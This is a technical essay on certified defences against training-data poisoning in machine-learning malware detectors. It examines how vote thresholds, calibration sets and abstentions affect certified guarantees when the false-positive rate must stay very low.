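*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the limit for working products at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. The limit is strict because benign files far outnumber malware, by about 80 to 1 on a network according to an estimate the paper cites. Suppose a detector scans 80,000 benign files and 1,000 pieces of malware. At an FPR of 1% it raises 800 false alarms, so even if it catches 95% of the malware, nearly half of its alarms are false. At 0.1% it raises 80 false alarms, and at 0.001% about one.

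Ordinary detectors perform well at a false-positive rate of 1% but less reliably at 0.1%. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2.6 million files from EMBER2024 and reported a detection rate only at 1%. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on EMBER and BODMAS, a smaller collection from 2019 and 2020, and also tested them on other collections. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) built S1Mal, a detector in which a language model reads a description of a program and answers 32 yes-or-no questions about its behaviour. Boosted trees then combine the answers with a score from the model's internal representation of the file to produce a verdict.

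| Detector | Test files | Malware detected at 1% FPR | Malware detected at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyce and colleagues | EMBER2024 | 94.48% | – |
| Vieira and colleagues | EMBER and BODMAS | 97.50% | 91.25% |
| The same model | TRITIUM (malware from 2022) | 96.28% | 81.10% |
| The same model | SOREL-20M | 35.46% | 14.78% |
| Basciano and colleagues | Later months of BODMAS | 93.47% (actual FPR 1.45%) | 59.15% |

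The drop on SOREL-20M, a collection of about 20 million files, shows how much a detection rate depends on the test data. It also limits the certified detection rate, which is the share of malware that a model flags at a fixed FPR with a certificate of a given size. If a model catches 14.78% of the malware, its certified detection rate can't be higher than that, because a certificate can't protect a detection that the model never makes.

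Overall accuracy is a poor guide to detection at such low rates. Basciano and colleagues compared S1Mal with a simpler version that used only the language model's internal representation. The two were almost equally likely to score a random piece of malware above a random benign file (99.46% for S1Mal and 99.43% for the simpler version), but at an FPR of 0.1%, S1Mal caught 59.15% of the malware and the simpler version caught 46.59%.

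### What certified accuracy leaves open

The published EMBER results for bagging, BagFlip, DPA and PECAN give certified accuracy without fixing the false-positive rate, so they can't show what certified accuracy a vendor would get at a rate of 0.1%.

With 3,000 parts, DPA gave wrong verdicts on 15.74% of clean test files, or about 31,480, even though those verdicts were certified against 600 modified training files. These errors would add nothing to the FPR if they were all missed malware, but would put it at about 31% if they were all false alarms, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the split. Even their undefended network, with 98.37% of verdicts correct, could have had an FPR anywhere from zero to 3.3%.

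Research on evasion certificates has the same problem. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows malware detectors and sets the ordinary ones to an FPR of 1%. It leaves the certifiable ones at a majority vote because changing the output might interfere with the certificates. This caution is unnecessary for DPA, at least, because the operator can move the threshold and calculate exactly how each certificate changes.

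### What a higher vote threshold does

Suppose an ensemble of *k* base classifiers flags a file when at least *t* of them vote "malicious". Each insertion or deletion can change at most one vote. If a piece of malware gets *v* votes, the attacker has to take away *v* − *t* + 1 of them before the file gets through. The malicious verdict therefore has a certified radius of

*r* = *v* − *t*.

A benign file with *v* votes stays unflagged until the attacker adds *t* − *v* votes, so its radius is

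*r* = *t* − 1 − *v*.

With 1,000 base classifiers, a trojan with 950 votes and a harmless program with 100 votes fare very differently as the threshold rises:

| Votes needed to flag a file | Radius for the trojan | Radius for the harmless program |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 399 |
| 700 | 250 | 599 |
| 900 | 50 | 799 |
| 990 | missed | 889 |

(DPA's usual rule, under which a tie gives a benign verdict, corresponds to a threshold of 501.)

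Raising the threshold from 500 to 900 votes increases the harmless program's margin by 400 votes and reduces the trojan's by 400. A high threshold therefore protects well against an attacker who wants a detector to block a popular app, but much less well against a malware author, who only has to remove the few votes by which the trojan clears the threshold.

A higher threshold also lowers the maximum radius for a malicious verdict, which is *k* − *t* when the vote is unanimous. With 3,000 parts and a threshold of 2,700 votes, that is 300 insertions, or 0.05% of EMBER's training set, compared with 1,499 under a majority vote. Bagging loses proportionally more. With bags of 300 files and a requirement that 90% of the votes be malicious, a unanimous verdict is certified against about 210 altered files instead of 1,384. Correcting for the use of only 1,000 bags to estimate the vote lowers the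 210 to around 165.

How high the threshold has to go depends on the benign files that look most like malware. If those rarely got more than 200 of 1,000 votes, the operator could set the threshold at 250, and the trojan's radius would rise to 700. DPA's results on EMBER suggest the opposite problem. Each certified false alarm there is a benign file that at least 2,701 of the 3,000 base classifiers called malicious. At an FPR of 0.1%, EMBER's test set allows only 100 false alarms. This leaves two possibilities for the 31,480 certified errors:

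- More than 100 of them are false alarms. The threshold must then be at least 2,702, and no malicious verdict can have a radius above 298.
- At most 100 of them are false alarms. The rest are then missed malware, so DPA missed at least 31% of the malware in the test set.

Neither case is good for a vendor. In the first, the guarantee would not cover the attack with 600 modified files that Zhang and colleagues tested, since it counts as 1,200 changes. The guarantee could still cover the attack that planted about 100 copies of one target, but only for malware that nearly all the base classifiers recognise. In the second case, the threshold might be low enough to leave a useful radius, but the detection rate would be well below that of an ordinary detector.

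### Certifying scores instead of votes

Most base classifiers produce a score, such as 0.93, before DPA turns it into a vote. Discarding the score makes it harder to set the threshold precisely and can make the target FPR unreachable. If all 1,000 base classifiers label the same 0.3% of benign files malicious, no vote threshold can bring the FPR down to 0.1% without switching detection off.

Averaging the scores is one way to keep this information, but if a score can be arbitrarily large, a single poisoned base classifier can move the average as far as the attacker likes. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, uses the median instead. The approach is called certified regression because it gives guarantees for models that predict numbers. The proof bounds how many training-set changes it takes to push the prediction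 past a chosen limit. This bound is sufficient for a detector when the limit is its detection threshold.

For example, suppose 1,001 base classifiers score a trojan, the threshold is 0.9, and 701 of the scores are above it. The median stays above 0.9 as long as at least 501 scores do. Each planted file can push only one score below 0.9, so the verdict survives 200 insertions. In general, if *a* of the *T* scores are on the same side of the threshold as the median, and *T* is odd, the radius is

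*r* = *a* − ⌈*T*/2⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

This is the same as a majority vote in which each base classifier votes "malicious" only if its score exceeds 0.9. The operator can therefore reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score for each vote, more votes, or both. For instance, requiring the 900th-highest of 1,000 scores to exceed 0.7 is the same as requiring at least 900 "malicious" votes, where each vote needs a score above 0.7.

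Which method is better depends on the base classifiers. Requiring higher scores works well if they give malware very high scores and unusual benign files only slightly raised ones. Requiring more votes works well if each false alarm comes from a different minority of classifiers. An operator could test combinations of the two on held-out files and keep the one that certifies the most malware at the target FPR.

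Like EnsembleCert, Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can account for how many changes each base classifier withstands, but it also covers inserted and deleted files.

This is easy to calculate for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training files most similar to the one being classified, say five of them, and takes the median of their labels. If all five are malicious, an attacker has to replace three to change the answer. For the trojan with 950 votes and a threshold of 900, the attacker needs to flip 51 base classifiers. If each takes three planted files instead of one, the radius is 3 × 51 − 1 = 152 instead of 50. The gain is useful because the radius is small at this threshold, but nearest-neighbour classifiers with only a few hundred training files each may not detect malware well enough to be worth using.

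In the paper's experiments, the guarantee covered the accuracy of up to 50% of test predictions when attackers could corrupt 1% of the training set, and up to 30% when they could corrupt 4%. These are the best results across several regression and classification datasets, and they don't carry over directly to malware detection at a low false-positive rate.

### An attacker can poison the threshold too

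The certificates above treat the threshold as fixed, but in practice the operator has to set it. Operators usually run the trained detector on a separate set of benign files, called a calibration set, and choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than the permitted share. With 10,000 calibration files and a target of 0.1%, the detector may flag ten of them. The threshold therefore sits just above the 11th-highest score, and the 9,989 files with lower scores have little effect on it.

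This is fragile even without an attacker. If the calibration files are a random sample of the benign files the detector will meet, the true FPR could easily be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Real files also change over time. Basciano and colleagues set S1Mal's threshold for an FPR of 1%, but it produced 1.45% on the test files. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had generally avoided this problem by picking the threshold from the test set, which a vendor can't do. As a result, they found, some published detection rates were off by 35% or more.

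An attacker can make it much worse with a few files. Suppose five malware files mislabeled as benign enter the calibration set, and the detector gives them very high scores. They use up half of the ten permitted false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to just above the sixth-highest genuine benign score. With eleven such files, no threshold below their scores would meet the target. If all the base classifiers classify those files as malicious, the detector would have to stop flagging anything. An operator would notice that, but might attribute a smaller rise to ordinary changes in software.

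Poisoned training data can also move the threshold, even if the calibration set is clean. In the earlier example, the trojan has 950 votes and the threshold is 900. An attacker who plants 25 training files could take 25 votes from the trojan, leaving 925. The same 25 base classifiers might also label the highest-scoring calibration files malicious, so the threshold could rise to 925 if the operator recalculates it. The trojan would still be flagged, but one more planted file could get it through. Recalculating the threshold after training therefore cuts the radius from *v* − *t* to (*v* − *t*)/2, rounded down.

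The simplest protection against this second problem is to keep the vote threshold fixed across retrainings. The full radius then applies, although the FPR may drift from its target as the models change. An operator who adjusts the threshold each time can still issue certificates, but has to use the halved radius.

The calibration set is easier to protect than the training data because it needs only benign files, and far fewer of them. Basciano and colleagues used a clean virtual machine to collect 198,461 benign files from installers, software repositories and a Windows installation image, and recorded where each file came from. A vendor could calibrate on a collection like this instead of on files from a public feed. But customers also run obscure tools and in-house programs, which are probably the most likely to cause false alarms and the least likely to be in such a collection.

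A larger calibration set would also help. With a million benign files, the threshold depends on about 1,000 scores, and five planted files would move it only from the 1,001st-highest score to the 996th. An operator can account for this shift in the certificate by assuming that some number of calibration files are planted and using the highest threshold they could cause.

Some of the calibration can also be done within each part of the training data, where a planted file affects only one vote. A part of 200 EMBER files has about 100 benign ones, which is enough to set a base classifier's FPR at roughly 5% or 10%, but not at 0.1%. The vote threshold would have to reduce the ensemble's FPR the rest of the way.

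### More parts or better base classifiers

At a low FPR, the radius depends on how far malware is above the threshold as well as on the number of parts. If a share *p* of the base classifiers recognise a trojan and the FPR target requires a share *q*, the radius is *k* × (*p* − *q*). Smaller parts raise *k* but tend to push *p* and *q* together, because weaker classifiers miss more malware and raise more false alarms. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern for a training set of 600,000 files:

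| Parts | Files per part | Votes for the trojan | Votes needed at 0.1% FPR | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,200 | 97% | 75% | 110 |
| 1,500 | 400 | 95% | 82% | 195 |
| 3,000 | 200 | 92% | 88% | 120 |
| 6,000 | 100 | 87% | 91% | missed |

Under a majority vote, the 6,000-part ensemble would look best, with a radius of about 2,220 for this trojan, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it wouldn't detect the trojan. Settings that researchers chose for certified accuracy may therefore be wrong for a working detector.

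The relationship between training-set size and detection rate is unknown for malware, and most of the available evidence comes from much larger training sets. Vieira and colleagues list results for an automatically tuned neural network that caught 95.6% of the malware on EMBER and 96.5% on SOREL-20M, both at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SOREL-20M has about 25 times as many labelled files, so extra data seems to add little once a detector has several hundred thousand files. But the two test sets differ, and the comparison doesn't show how well a classifier trained on 200 files would do.

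The relevance of the training data also matters. Joyce and colleagues trained one detector on all 2.6 million files in EMBER2024's training set and another on only its 26,000 Linux programs. The Linux-only detector was slightly better at ranking Linux malware above benign Linux programs. An operator could therefore train a separate DPA ensemble for each file format. The guarantee would still hold because a file's format doesn't depend on the rest of the training set, but it would be small for rare formats. Split into parts of 200 files, the Linux programs would fill only 130 parts, so under a majority vote the radius could never exceed 65.

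Voting itself appears to help at very low FPRs. Nguyen and colleagues combined several models of the same type, including sets of five that differed only in their random seed, and used the disagreement among them to help decide which files to flag. On SOREL-20M, their best method raised detection from 69% to 80% at an actual FPR of 0.001%. But each of those models was trained on the full training set. DPA's base classifiers are each trained on much less data, and voting often could not cancel their errors on EMBER, because at least nine in ten classifiers agreed on each certified mistake.

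S1Mal suggests how a shared feature extractor could improve the base classifiers. After removing near-copies from BODMAS, Basciano and colleagues had only 11,562 malware samples to divide among training, validation and testing. The language model had already been trained on other data to process program descriptions, so the boosted trees on top had much less to learn. A DPA ensemble would have to run the language model only once per scanned file, and all the base classifiers could share its output.

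Nobody appears to have built such an ensemble, and S1Mal would need changes first. It sorts numbers such as file sizes into classes whose boundaries depend on the training files, and it orders a program's capabilities by how rare they are among benign training files. To keep DPA's guarantee, an operator would have to fit both steps on trusted data, along with the scaling and feature selection in Vieira and colleagues' detector.

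### What abstentions cost

An operator may want to act only on verdicts certified at some minimum radius *R*. The detector then abstains on any file whose vote count falls between *t* − *R* and *t* + *R* − 1, and a person or another system has to classify that file.

The workload can be far greater than that from false alarms. At DPA's abstention rate of 5.20% on clean EMBER files, a vendor that scans 100,000 files a day would have 5,200 to review, compared with at most 100 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%. If each review took ten minutes, the abstentions would occupy more than 100 analysts for a full working day. PECAN, which also covers a trigger of up to three features, would leave 56,420 files. (These rates come from a test set that is half malware and from a majority vote, so a working detector's rates could differ a lot in either direction.)

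Few operators could have a person review every abstention, but they don't have to. The detector can fall back on its ordinary verdict and mark it as uncertified, which adds no work and loses only the guarantee. S1Mal does something similar when a file's score is close to the threshold, giving a verdict but also marking the file for closer inspection. Analysts can then review the marked files that matter most, such as new programs that are spreading quickly. Nguyen and colleagues found that files on which their models were uncertain were more likely to be misclassified or to belong to new malware families, so reviewing some of them would be useful even without an attack.

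Attackers could also cause abstentions on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on PECAN, and this takes fewer planted files than changing a verdict. Suppose the trojan has 950 votes, the threshold is 500 and the operator requires a radius of 300. The attacker needs 451 planted files to get the trojan through, but only 151 to make the detector abstain. Zhang and colleagues recommend a fallback method or human review when the detector abstains. If the fallback is an ordinary detector trained on the same public feed, the attacker can try to poison it too, and its verdicts are not certified.

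### Training and running thousands of models

Training many small models on EMBER is practical. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 networks for PECAN on EMBER in 1.3 hours, and 400 networks with half as many passes over the data in 0.6 hours. At that pace, the 300 passes they used for the 3,000-part ensemble against three-feature triggers would take about four hours, plus some overhead for handling so many models. Ponte and colleagues trained an ordinary boosted-tree detector on about 600,000 files in four minutes, excluding feature extraction.

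Scanning accounts for most of the computation over time, but it stays manageable if the base classifiers are small, because the detector extracts each file's features only once. A network with 100 units in a single hidden layer has about 235,000 weights if it reads EMBER's 2,351 features. Three thousand of these networks would need about 700 million multiplications per file, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second. They would also need about 2.8 gigabytes of memory, which is reasonable for a server but a lot for antivirus software on a customer's laptop.

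Methods that repeat heavier computation are much slower. In EXE-Bench's tests on an ordinary processor, one neural network took about 0.02 seconds per file, while a certifiable version that classified 100 altered copies of each file took about three seconds. Ponte and colleagues estimate that computing its evasion certificates would have required about 4,000 copies per file, which was beyond their hardware. PECAN's trigger checks take seconds with the simple networks that Zhang and colleagues used for malware, but certifying a single image took 42 minutes with a more precise verification tool and 100 large image networks.

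One advantage of a high vote threshold is that the detector can stop early on benign files. Suppose 1,000 base classifiers vote one after another, the threshold is 900 malicious votes and the operator wants a radius of 50. Once 151 classifiers have voted "benign", the file can get at most 849 malicious votes. That is 51 short of the threshold, so the benign verdict is certified however the rest vote. If nine in ten classifiers vote "benign", this takes about 168 votes on average instead of 1,000. Most scanned files are benign, so the saving could be large. Certifying a malicious verdict at the same radius takes 950 malicious votes, so malicious files offer no similar saving.

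Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that organisations with few resources may be unable to afford certified defenses and suggest offering them as cloud services. A vendor could run the full ensemble on its own servers and send customers the verdicts, but customers would have to upload each new file, or at least its features, and wait for an answer. Their tests used research benchmarks and so don't show how many files a day such a service could handle or how often it would raise a false alarm on customers' software.
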